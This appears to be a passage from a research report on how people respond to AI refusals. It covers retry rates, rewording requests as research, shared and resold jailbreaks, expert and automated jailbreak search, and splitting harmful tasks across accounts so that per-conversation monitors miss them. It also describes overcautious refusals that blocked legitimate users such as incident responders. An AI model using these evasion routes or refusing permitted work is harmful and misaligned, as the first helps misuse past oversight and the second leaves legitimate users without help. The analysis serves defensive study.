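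The exact match between departures and retries is contrived. With 1,500 retries instead of 3,000, and the platform still refusing nine in ten, the refusal rate would fall to 0.77 percent and somebody would probably notice. The two could match by chance in one month, but for the rate to stay level over years, something has to keep correcting it. That could be the users' loop or the provider's own adjustments.

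### When adaptation raises the refusal rate

When users mostly retry and the platform mostly refuses them again, refusals accumulate, so a level refusal rate is a sign that few people are adapting. Roughly, the rate rises if retries add more refusals than departing users remove. In the example, both numbers are 2,700 (90 percent of 3,000), so the rate stays level.

Users who learn from their failures change this balance. If the platform refuses only 60 percent of retries, keeping the refusal rate level takes about 4,500 retries. The other 40 percent get answers, which would raise the violation rate to about 0.25 percent if the checks caught them all. Learning should therefore show up in one of the two rates, unless the rewording also gets past the checks.

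Automated retries are easy to see in a platform's refusal rate. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. Suppose a model complies with 1 percent of attempts, each independent of the last. An attacker who has 100 attempts and stops after succeeding will succeed about 63 percent of the time and send 63 requests on average, nearly all of which the model refuses. A hundred such attackers would raise the example platform's refusal rate from 0.9 to about 1.5 percent while completing only about 63 tasks. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more broadly for users flagged as potentially high risk, which would make persistence even more visible in the refusal rate.

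Ordinary users seem less persistent. In the chat logs Kireyev studied, refusals more often led people to stop writing than to try again, which would hold the rate down. But few people in such logs are likely to be determined criminals.

After safeguards tighten, the refusal rate will most likely jump and then decline, as people first retry and then learn what gets refused or leave the platform. The jump is weak evidence of adaptation, since stricter safeguards refuse more requests even if nobody changes their behavior. The decline is better evidence, but a half-yearly figure will not show it if it takes only a few days.

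### Other explanations for a level line

The rates may have stayed level because the new safeguard caught nothing that the old one missed. Users would then have no reason to change their behavior, and the mix of first requests and retries would stay the same, whereas adaptation would replace first requests with retries. A provider could test which explanation is right by applying the stricter safeguard to a random half of its accounts and comparing the two halves, although jailbreaks shared between them would make any difference harder to see.

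Published rates may also stay level because the test is too easy. By 2025 OpenAI's models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests. OpenAI concluded that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes, and switched to harder conversations that its models had handled badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes new, harder safeguard tests. Harder tests can also keep rates level, because if a company keeps rebuilding its test from whatever the current model gets wrong, its models can improve for years while the score barely changes. OpenAI therefore warns against comparing scores from different system cards.

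A provider can check whether a test set is out of date by running it and a fresh sample of harmful requests from live traffic on the same model. If the model does well on the test set and badly on the sample, the test set no longer resembles what people ask. Users may have adapted to refusals, or a new scam or type of product may have appeared. To tell these apart, reviewers would have to check whether the new requests are old tasks in different words.

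A provider might also keep its flag rate level by adjusting its threshold, the classifier score above which it blocks a request. Suppose the provider has enough staff to review 1 percent of traffic and sets the threshold to flag exactly that much, which is 10,000 requests on the example platform. If 3,000 harmful requests disappear, the provider lowers the threshold until 3,000 harmless ones replace them, and the flag rate is still about 1 percent. Reviewers would notice, because only 70 percent of the flagged requests would now be harmful. The provider could find out whether tuning or retries had kept the rate level by freezing the threshold for a month. The flag rate would fall if the cause was tuning and stay level if it was retries.

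Anthropic and OpenAI adjust their classifiers, though there is no sign that either aims for a fixed flag rate. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works on false alarms. Later, Help Net Security reports, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it describes the safeguards as equally robust. If that is right, the block rate on live traffic more than halved for reasons that have little to do with misuse. Changes this large could easily outweigh the effect of users adapting to refusals.

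Finally, safeguards may have improved while attempts increased. Suppose the platform now answers 5 percent of harmful requests instead of 10, but receives 20,000 of them instead of 10,000. It still gives 1,000 forbidden answers, so the violation rate stays at about 0.1 percent. But refusals rise to 19,000, and the refusal rate goes from 0.9 to 1.9 percent. This can therefore explain a level violation rate, but not a level refusal rate as well, unless the provider happened to cut its false alarms by the right amount in the same period.

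When only the violation rate is level, the provider would need to know who is sending the additional requests. If users are adapting, the requests should come from people the provider has already refused. If demand is growing, they should come from new users, and similar requests should also increase on rival platforms that have not changed their safeguards. Account records can mislead because someone who opens a second account after a ban looks like a new user.

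## Rephrasing and retrying after a refusal

People often ask a chatbot for the same thing twice. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of everyday chatbot use, 61.5 percent of all conversations and 80 percent of coding conversations went beyond the first exchange. Participants who got a poor answer could try again, switch tools or drop the task. One stopped after a long coding session because it felt like too much work, and another went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT did well.

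The study is a useful baseline because it was not about refusals. If most conversations continue anyway, a second message after a refusal is weak evidence that the refusal prompted it. Establishing that would require knowing what the same person would have done if the model had answered.

### A natural experiment in chat logs

To measure how refusals affect whether users send another message, a company could refuse a random half of its users, but it would then have to answer the other half, including requests it considers harmful. Kireyev instead relies on the models' inconsistency with near-identical prompts, so chance partly determines which users get a refusal. One can then compare how often refused and answered users send another message.

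In the largest set of logs, for example, one request for fan fiction appears word for word in ten conversations. GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. For one of the nine refusals, a statistical model trained on other conversations put the chance that the user would have continued after an answer at 29 percent. The user stopped, so this conversation counts as a loss of 0.29. The same calculation for every refused conversation gives

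effect of refusal = average of (1 if the user continued, otherwise 0) − (predicted chance of continuing after an answer)

Kireyev then corrects the predictions using the conversations in which the model did answer, giving the most weight to the prompts it was most likely to refuse. This gives a drop of 13.4 percentage points for this version of GPT-4 Turbo.

The adjustment makes a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. But people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does, and after adjustment the gap shrinks to 3 points, which could easily be chance. The adjusted results can still be wrong if a factor not captured by the prompt's text and risk score affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. In six of the 13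 usable cases, such a factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn the result.

The logs come from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demo site where visitors chose among many models in the spring and summer of 2023. WildChat contains conversations with a free chatbot that served OpenAI's models, and the study uses those from 2023 to July 2025. Some of the 15 models appear in more than one pool of users, which makes 19 combinations of model and pool. Estimates for six combinations were too imprecise to use. Five had fewer than 500 refusals, and in the sixth, Llama-2-13b-chat refused so predictably that few answered prompts remained for comparison.

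In seven of the other 13 combinations, a refusal lowered the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. Few of these users would have continued even after an answer, so the refusal eliminated between a quarter and a half of the follow-up messages. For example, the study's figures imply that about 34 percent of the people whom the original GPT-4 refused would have written again if it had answered, but about 17 percent did.

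The effect depends on the users as well as the model. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in WildChat's general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with extra risky prompts. The wording may matter too. GPT-4 Turbo lost 16.6 points with short refusals and 9.6 with long ones. The margins of error overlap, but the difference fits the finding in *Let Them Down Easy!* that people mind a flat refusal more than an explained one.

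Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the drop shrank from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points. Users may have been getting used to refusals, but the margins of error overlap here too, and the versions differed in who used them and what they refused.

### The people who write again

The 13 usable combinations contain 22,242 refused conversations. Users sent another message in 3,046 of them, or about 14 percent, and 2,651 of those messages contained text. Kireyev had an AI model sort them by content and compared them with messages that followed an answer.

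| What the next message does | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rewords the request | 58% | 83% |
| Escalates, for instance with a jailbreak | 20% | 7% |
| Changes the subject | 10% | 8% |
| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Thanks the model or makes small talk | 3% | 1% |
| Other | 2% | 1% |

The first row is less informative than it looks because people often ask for a refined version of an answer they have just received. Escalation is a clearer sign of persistence and is three times as common after a refusal.

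Together, the first two rows account for 78 percent of the messages sent after a refusal. But users persisted in about 9 percent of all refused conversations, or 11 percent counting the blank messages, which Kireyev also interprets as persistence.

In one pool, the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations in WildChat's risky sample, a refusal seemed to raise the chance that the user would send another message, by an estimated 8.2 percentage points. Here too, 78 percent of the non-empty follow-up messages repeated or escalated the request.

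This increase is not distinguishable from zero, because so many of the conversations came from the same people. Of the pool's 29,936 conversations, 76 percent came from internet addresses that appear more than once. Repeated conversations from one user reflect that person's habits, so they are not independent evidence. Treating every conversation as independent gives a plausible range of 6.0 to 10.3 points. Grouping them by user increases the margin of error more than sixfold, and the range becomes −5.9 to +22.2. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points, also not distinguishable from zero. The apparent increase therefore came mostly from particular people who kept trying.

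Those people may matter more for harm than the average user. If the tenth of conversations in which users persist includes most of the people who would have completed a harmful task, users giving up in the other nine tenths prevents very little harm. It could prevent a lot if the persistent users are mainly hobbyists testing the model. The logs don't show which is true because they don't record what users did with the answers.

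Persistent users can also raise the refusal rate. WildChat used a fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo with constant settings, yet the refusal rate in its risky sample rose from 8.4 percent in November 2023 to 25.4 percent in March 2024. The most likely explanation is that the requests changed. Heavy users who resubmitted refused requests could account for part of the rise, as could a new trend in role-play.

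### What it means when a user stops

The logs can't be used to distinguish users who lost interest from users who opened another company's chatbot. This is the study's most important limitation for understanding displacement, because the first group counts as prevented misuse and the second as possibly displaced misuse.

A user who stops writing may still be on the site. Kireyev measures only whether people continue a conversation and makes no claim about whether they come back. The study counts a conversation as over even if the user starts a new one with the same request a minute later. In three of the largest WildChat samples, around four fifths of the matched pairs of similar prompts came from a single address. Some people evidently send the same request in separate conversations, although the pairs don't show whether a refusal prompted them to.

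Some people stop using a chatbot for good after one bad experience. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45 percent of long-term abandonments followed a single failure. But bank customers can usually telephone the bank instead, and misusers also have alternatives.

The method also works only for requests that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. If the model refuses every time, there are no answered copies to compare with, which is largely why Llama-2-13b-chat dropped out. When a model is inconsistent, users have a good reason to try again, because the next attempt may succeed. The method can't show how people respond to consistent refusals, which is what matters for the most dangerous requests. The idea that firm refusals discourage people while mild ones encourage them therefore remains untested.

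The models and users are also not typical of today. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. Kireyev says the users lean towards enthusiasts and testers, and warns against applying the figures to consumer products. The study includes only conversations that open in English. Its threshold for a risky prompt is also low, and its published examples are mostly fiction, role-play and insults. Someone who wanted a violent scene for a story may give up more readily than someone committing fraud.

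### What a different stated purpose changes

A benchmark pilot published in July 2026 by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, offers some evidence of how often retrying after a refusal would succeed. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the pilot, which put nearly 2,500 prompts to 27 models, with one attempt per prompt and no follow-up. Around a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

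Presenting the same requests as research, with the technical content unchanged, raised the share that models complied with from 17 to 42 percent. This implies that someone whose first request has failed can gain considerably from a small change. Suppose a model answers 17 of 100 requests that have a plainly harmful purpose, then answers 42 when the same requests are presented as research. It must have refused at least 25 of those 42 the first time, so the new purpose reverses at least 30 percent of the 83 refusals. If the two sets of answered requests don't overlap, the figure is 51 percent.

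A second edition, from October 2026, found a smaller gain. ČT24's *Mnohým AI chybí dostatečná opatření při dotazech vztažených k terorismu, varuje zpráva* (2026) reports that standard models gave usable answers to 1.9 percent of requests from a self-declared terrorist and 16.9 percent from a self-declared safety researcher. By the same arithmetic, changing the stated purpose reverses 15 to 17 percent of refusals. The two editions tested different sets of models, so the smaller gain does not show that models improved between July and October. The pilot's 27 models included two with refusals removed, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, whereas the October averages cover only standard models.

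Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told The National (*Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*, 2026) that a model that refuses someone who says they are a terrorist but answers someone who says they are a researcher "has been made polite", not safe. He has a point, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. But real researchers make the same claim, and a model that ignored it would have to refuse them too. A provider that wants to tell real researchers from impostors needs some way of checking who is asking.

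The arithmetic above assumes that each request is the first the model has seen. Real users often reword within the same conversation, where the model still has access to the original purpose and may be more likely to refuse. A provider may also notice the pattern and suspend the account. But a user can also try more than twice. A test with one attempt per prompt can't show which of these effects is stronger, and because it involves no users, it can't show how many people would think of rewording.

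Tech Against Terrorism calls the pilot a conservative floor because it used single questions in English and covered only 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. That seems right for what a persistent person could get a model to write on the subjects tested, but it doesn't follow for the other 125 kinds, which models may refuse more or less often. The pilot also doesn't establish a floor for harm. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the October report says the benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on it.

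The second edition does grade models in a way that suits persistent users. A model fails if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100. Researchers put 627 requests to the models, and 81 of the 134 that they ranked gave a complete answer. Another 51 gave useful advice, and only two, both made by Anthropic according to LBC, passed. A model could refuse more than 99 percent of these requests and still fail. This is harsh as a description of what a casual user would meet, but a determined one may need only a single good answer. (Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that the benchmark was welcome as one signal among many, though he objected to the report's recommendations.)

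How much rewording a user needs also depends on the model. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that in the pilot some models fully refused almost 90 percent of requests, while one leading product refused fewer than half. The comparison among the best-known chatbots was uneven, however, because researchers tested a paid, more advanced version of Claude but the lightest consumer setting of its rivals, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. Refusals also varied by subject, with models refusing about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms, so there was often no refusal to get around.

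### Warnings that come with an answer

Full refusals made up 57 percent of the pilot's responses. Another 15 percent opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. A user who reads one of these responses to the end has no need to ask again. But a check of only the opening lines would count them as refusals, giving a refusal rate of 72 percent.

Kireyev had a similar problem. Two AI classifiers agreed on 89 percent of first responses overall, but for GPT-4o mini in general traffic, of the responses that the first classifier labeled as refusals, the second labeled 82 percent as answers. With the second classifier's labels, six of the seven significant drops in continuation remain and the one for Vicuna-13b disappears. The main result holds up fairly well, but the number of refusals counted for a particular model can depend heavily on the classifier.

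### Why people ask again

Many users who ask again think the model has misunderstood them, and they are often right. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal, and interviewed six users at length. When one remarked that a single drink now made him tired, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. Another, who was thinking about a prayer, was irritated when the model replied that it could not break curses for her.

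Both wanted the model to ask what they had meant. Someone who knows that a request is harmless will naturally see a refusal as a misunderstanding, and people usually respond to a misunderstanding by explaining themselves again. The interviews don't show how often people did this, but they suggest that rewording a request doesn't necessarily mean someone has bad intent.

Users stop retrying in different ways. One man was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. A woman moved to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her request. A third user accepted that the refusal was a safety measure but still needed help and felt that nobody could give it.

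Whether people reword a request also depends on whether they recognise the refusal. One participant in a study by Tang and colleagues preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could tell from a blunt one that something she had said had triggered it. Blunt refusals are considerate towards honest users, but misusers get the same hint. The study covered a small group of American volunteers talking about mental health, and a fraudster may think quite differently about a refusal.

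Professionals with a job to finish may be the most persistent. Kumari reports in *Decoded* that Hugging Face's engineers met repeated refusals while they investigated a break-in at the company. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, said that they tried several models before switching to an open one, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. They could hardly give up with more than 17,000 logged events to get through, a figure given in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

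The engineers would have looked much like determined attackers to the providers whose models refused them. The providers would have seen a series of blocked requests about hacking, and then no further requests.

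## Shared jailbreak prompts and resold access

Someone who doesn't want to keep rewording a request can copy a prompt that another person has already found to work. Many people can use the same prompt until the provider notices and patches the model or its filters.

### The cost of a copied prompt

In time, the average cost of using a shared jailbreak is

cost per use = (time to find it ÷ number of uses before the patch) + time to copy it

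Suppose that improved safeguards raise the time it takes to find a jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours, while copying one still takes a minute. Someone who finds a jailbreak and uses it once now spends 421 minutes instead of 11. If people use the same jailbreak 1,000 times, the average time per use rises by less than half a minute, to about 1.4 minutes. Stronger safeguards therefore do little to deter people who copy jailbreaks. They have to deter the finder, who spends the whole seven hours and presumably wants something in return, such as money, credit among hobbyists or the harmful help itself.

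Providers also notice a prompt sooner when users share it. In the next example, also invented, the provider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing each use of a prompt and then needs a week to patch it.

| | Kept private | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 5 | 1,000 |
| Average time until the provider notices | 200 days | 1 day |
| Uses before the provider notices | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uses during the week of patching | 35 | 7,000 |
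| Total uses | 1,035 | 8,000 |
| Search time per use | 24 seconds | 3 seconds |

The public prompt gets 200 times as much use per day but only about eight times as much in total, because it lasts eight days instead of 207. Nearly all of its use comes after the provider has noticed it. Halving the patching time would cut the public total to 4,500 and barely change the private one. Doubling the chance of noticing would halve the private total, roughly, and cut the public one only to 7,500. So a provider needs fast patches against public prompts and sharp detection against private ones. (In practice its staff can also read the forums, and may find a public prompt well before its thousandth use.)

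A new model can make a whole collection of jailbreak prompts obsolete, while a patch deals with only one. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of jailbreaks that other AI models wrote to beat its earlier models. On the prompts about high-risk biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused unsafe help 5.8 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 percent of the time. On the cybersecurity prompts, Sol refused 59.0 percent of the time and Astra 91.5 percent. OpenAI ran these tests without its production filters.

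The comparison favors Astra because attackers wrote the prompts with earlier models in mind, and prompts written against Astra would presumably succeed more often. Old prompts also remain more effective on cheaper models. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the family, refused 73.8 percent of the high-risk biology set, so roughly one in four prompts still worked on the bare model.

If old prompts stop working on new models, users should look for new ones after each release, and there is some sign that they do. *Dark AI* (2026), by the cybersecurity company BI.ZONE, analysed more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground forums. Over 77 percent were about getting round public models' restrictions, and discussion peaked in December 2025 and January 2026, just after several large developers released new models. But new models attract attention for other reasons too, and a count of posts doesn't show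 how many people used what they read.

### From free prompts to paid access

At first people shared mostly in the open. ShareGPT, a website that has since closed, encouraged visitors to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations". Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) use 90,665 of these conversations in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They read a sample from ShareGPT and two hacker events, and found that in most of the conversations people were asking ordinary questions or testing what the system could do.

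By the middle of 2023 criminals were also selling access. Rapid7, another security company, reports in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that one fraud assistant launched around then for a few hundred dollars a month. The creator of its best-known rival, WormGPT, shut it down in August 2023, but other sellers took over the name. Rapid7 finds that their products share no code with the original and are often wrappers, thin programs that send the customer's request to a commercial model together with a jailbreak.

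A wrapper lets the finder sell access to a jailbreak without revealing the prompt. Customers can't post the prompt on a forum, and the seller can replace it after a patch without telling anyone. In the table's terms, the seller has many users and some of the secrecy of a private prompt. But all the customers' requests go through the seller's accounts, so a provider that traces those accounts can cut everyone off at once.

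BI.ZONE reports prices of $6 to $990 a month for models sold as uncensored, about 30 percent of which are public models with a built-in jailbreak. Rapid7 mentions professional systems that cost thousands of dollars. These are advertised prices, and Rapid7 says many products in this market are short-lived or fraudulent. Both companies sell protection against cybercrime and benefit when readers worry about it, so their claim that much of the merchandise is poor is more credible.

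Others sell accounts. Google's threat intelligence group found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97 percent off, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider bans the account. Okta, which sells login security, reports discounts of 70 to 90 percent in *Inside the underground market for AI access* and traces the accounts to fake sign-ups and hijacked customer accounts.

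Under a replacement guarantee, the seller covers the cost of replacing banned accounts as a business expense. If a seller pays $2 for a stolen account and it lasts ten days, a month of guaranteed access costs the seller $6 in accounts. If the provider starts banning accounts after five days, the cost rises to $12, and the buyer may have to pay more but still has access.

The average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew, according to Google findings reported in Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Faster bans could explain the increase, but so could growing demand or a shift towards more expensive subscriptions. The same Google research, published on 8 September, found that demand centres on Claude, Gemini and AI coding tools, and that the cost of powerful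 models is the main obstacle for attackers, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

The account market is limited evidence of displacement, because many buyers may simply want a cheap subscription. In one case, a thief used a stolen key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits would have been worth about $600,000, according to Biometric Update. Nothing in the report links the theft to refusals.

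A resold account gets around a ban and hides the buyer's identity, but it usually comes with the same refusals as any other account, so the buyer still needs a jailbreak for anything the model won't do. The exception is an account that the provider has approved for sensitive work. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals a version of its service in which Astra completes 92 percent of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 2.4 percent under ordinary safeguards. Someone who stole one of those accounts would rarely need a jailbreak to get such exploits. OpenAI lists compromised trusted users among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on additional account security before they get this access.

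### Whether jailbreaks are becoming more complex

If users and providers are in an arms race, the jailbreaks people write should become more elaborate as safeguards improve. Creo and colleagues looked for this trend in 2,224,629 real conversations from six public collections. Nearly 90% of the conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which Kireyev also used to study retries. The rest include conversations from ShareGPT and two DEF CON hacker conferences.

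The study uses software that scores text for toxicity to classify conversations. It counts a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages score above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's do. By this rule, about 5 percent of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

Creo and colleagues sampled 103,981 conversations and measured their complexity in 12 ways. The measures include a message's length, vocabulary variety and reading level, how far a compression program can shrink it, and how well a small language model can predict it.

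Creo and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random message from the first group scores higher than a random message from the second, minus the chance that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and 1 means that the first group always does. They treat anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible, and 33 of their 36 comparisons fall in that range. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, which means that a message from a successful jailbreak is longer than one from an ordinary conversation in about 60 of 100 random pairs, ignoring ties.

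The trends over time come only from WildChat. Users' messages stayed about as complex and toxic, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute this drop to an update. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and they doubt that attackers and defenders are in an escalating arms race.

The data are a poor test of this because the rule for finding jailbreaks picks out rude conversations. If a user swears at a chatbot and it swears back, the exchange counts as a successful jailbreak, but an ingenious, polite request that gets polite instructions for fraud counts as normal. The most harmful jailbreaks are probably misclassified as normal.

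Even with a better rule, a message's complexity would be a bad guide to the effort behind it, because a short prompt can take weeks to find and anyone can paste a long one in seconds. Sharing makes complexity an even worse guide, since most people who send a shared prompt had no part in writing it.

None of the complexity distributions follows a power law, in which extreme values are unusually common, and Creo and colleagues also take this as a sign of natural limits. But the alternatives they tested, the exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either. Very complex jailbreaks would be rarer under them, though many people could use a single one if it were shared.

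A narrower finding still holds and is useful. Most people who provoke a chatbot do not write anything elaborate, and the public as a whole showed no sign of escalating. Providers could still be in a race with a small number of skilled people whose prompts everybody else copies. Creo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, warning that experts might develop sophisticated jailbreaks for laypeople to replicate.

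### What it costs to find a new one

Expert testing suggests that jailbreaks have become much harder to find in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

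The testers needed only ten minutes for the first model because they found and applied a weakness that was already public. For the second model, which took seven hours, they had to develop a new attack. Part of the fortyfold increase therefore comes from the difference between copying an attack and inventing one. The comparison mainly shows that the testers could no longer rely on what others had published, which may matter more to an ordinary misuser than the seven hours.

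Jailbreaking has become harder for some kinds of misuse than for others. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Providers have put their best filters on misuse they fear could be catastrophic, so the added effort has hindered fraudsters much less than would-be bioterrorists. The institute also found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

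Cybersecurity is now getting more protection, but the institute's team still developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

It is hard to judge from experts' hours how much effort a criminal would need to find a jailbreak. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute's team unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance and a view of its safety monitor's reasoning. An outsider has none of this and would probably take longer, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. But thousands of outsiders can search at once, and only one has to succeed and tell the others.

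Software can also do some of the searching for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI ran a similar search before it released GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. If attackers automate too, finding a jailbreak will depend less on human patience and more on the price of computing, or on how easily attackers can steal it.

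The most recent results favour the defenders. For Astra, OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks and gave them more information about what its filters blocked than customers get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches, which drew on still more inside knowledge, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks no longer led to a qualifying exploit.

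Direct requests have also become less likely to work. In SecureBio's tests, with biological safeguards switched on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. About a sixth of the requests it should have refused still got through, though SecureBio cautioned in its assessment of Sol that the answers vary considerably in how risky they are.

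Developers and hackers don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic argued that another reported bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic is judging its own product, but its test is sensible, because a bypass that yields only what weaker models give freely adds little to harmful assistance. Anthropic still trained a better classifier to block this bypass, so publicity led to a patch even for one the company considered minor.

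### Whether the answers are any good

Evidence conflicts on how useful the answers from jailbroken models are. The UK AI Security Institute says the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. BI.ZONE says the code people get from public models with shared prompts usually contains errors and fails to run.

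Both may be right, because they describe different prompts and different tasks. The institute's experts keep working until they have a jailbreak that preserves the model's abilities, whereas forum users take what is posted. Code is also easier to get wrong, since a program with one serious mistake may not run, while an explanation with one mistake can still be mostly correct. BI.ZONE gives no comparison with the same models on permitted tasks, so some of those errors may have nothing to do with the jailbreak. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

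When a jailbreak gets a model to do something forbidden, OpenAI uses a benchmark of software exploits to measure how much worse the model has become at the task, and considers the result when rating the jailbreak's severity. This is the right comparison for deciding whether a workaround provides comparably useful help. Published results across many jailbreaks and several kinds of misuse would settle much of the question.

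Shared prompts also save less time when the answers are poor. Suppose copying a prompt takes a minute, one script in ten works, and testing each script takes half an hour. Getting a working script then takes about five hours on average, nearly all of it spent on testing. Someone who can quickly spot or repair a broken script gets there much faster, and BI.ZONE finds that skilled attackers can assemble working code from the fragments. A novice can copy the same prompt just as easily but may never get a program that runs.

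## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

Some harmful tasks need no jailbreak because each request they involve is allowed on its own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes people who applied for jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment, for example to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same help. The harm came from combining the answers into a fraudulent application.

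If such a fraud takes twelve requests and the model answers them all, even a perfect check of each answer would find no violations, because no single answer breaks a rule. A better filter for single requests wouldn't help either, since to block the fraud it would have to refuse the same cover letter to everyone.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that models used together enabled misuse that none of them enabled alone. Brown and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark that split tasks were harder to detect than ordinary jailbreaks, and that defences that consider a user's whole history did better but still often failed.

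Not everyone who spreads a task over several questions is avoiding a refusal. Before a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues treat this as a split task, but their account doesn't suggest that ChatGPT had refused him first, and people planning anything ask questions as they come up. Without an earlier refusal, the safeguards failed to catch this misuse but did not displace it.

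### Who can see the pieces

| Where the user sends the pieces | What a filter on single requests sees | What the provider sees | What other providers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | One piece at a time | All the pieces, in order | Nothing |
| Several accounts with one provider | One piece at a time | All the pieces, but not that they belong together | Nothing |
| Several providers | One piece at a time | Only the pieces it receives | Only the pieces they receive |

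Only the user sees the whole task in every case.

The difference between the first two rows is large in practice. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught essentially all the tasks that stayed within a conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread across accounts.

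Providers can sometimes recognize a split task afterwards. In 2025, attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty targets worldwide, giving it small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

A provider can't always tell from its own logs whether separate requests are parts of one harmful task. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of such a task. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that the logs can be identical in both cases, because the user combines the answers where the provider can't see. In practice, timing or other traces often link accounts to one person. The proof applies when such traces are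 absent or look the same in both cases.

### What counts as harmful assistance

Writing a scam email for someone clearly counts as harmful assistance, because it brings them closer to completing a harmful task. It is harder to judge whether helping with only one piece of such a task counts.

In its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic considers a hard case in which a thousand users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and a few may want to hurt someone. Anthropic thinks Claude should probably answer, because the information is useful and easy to find.

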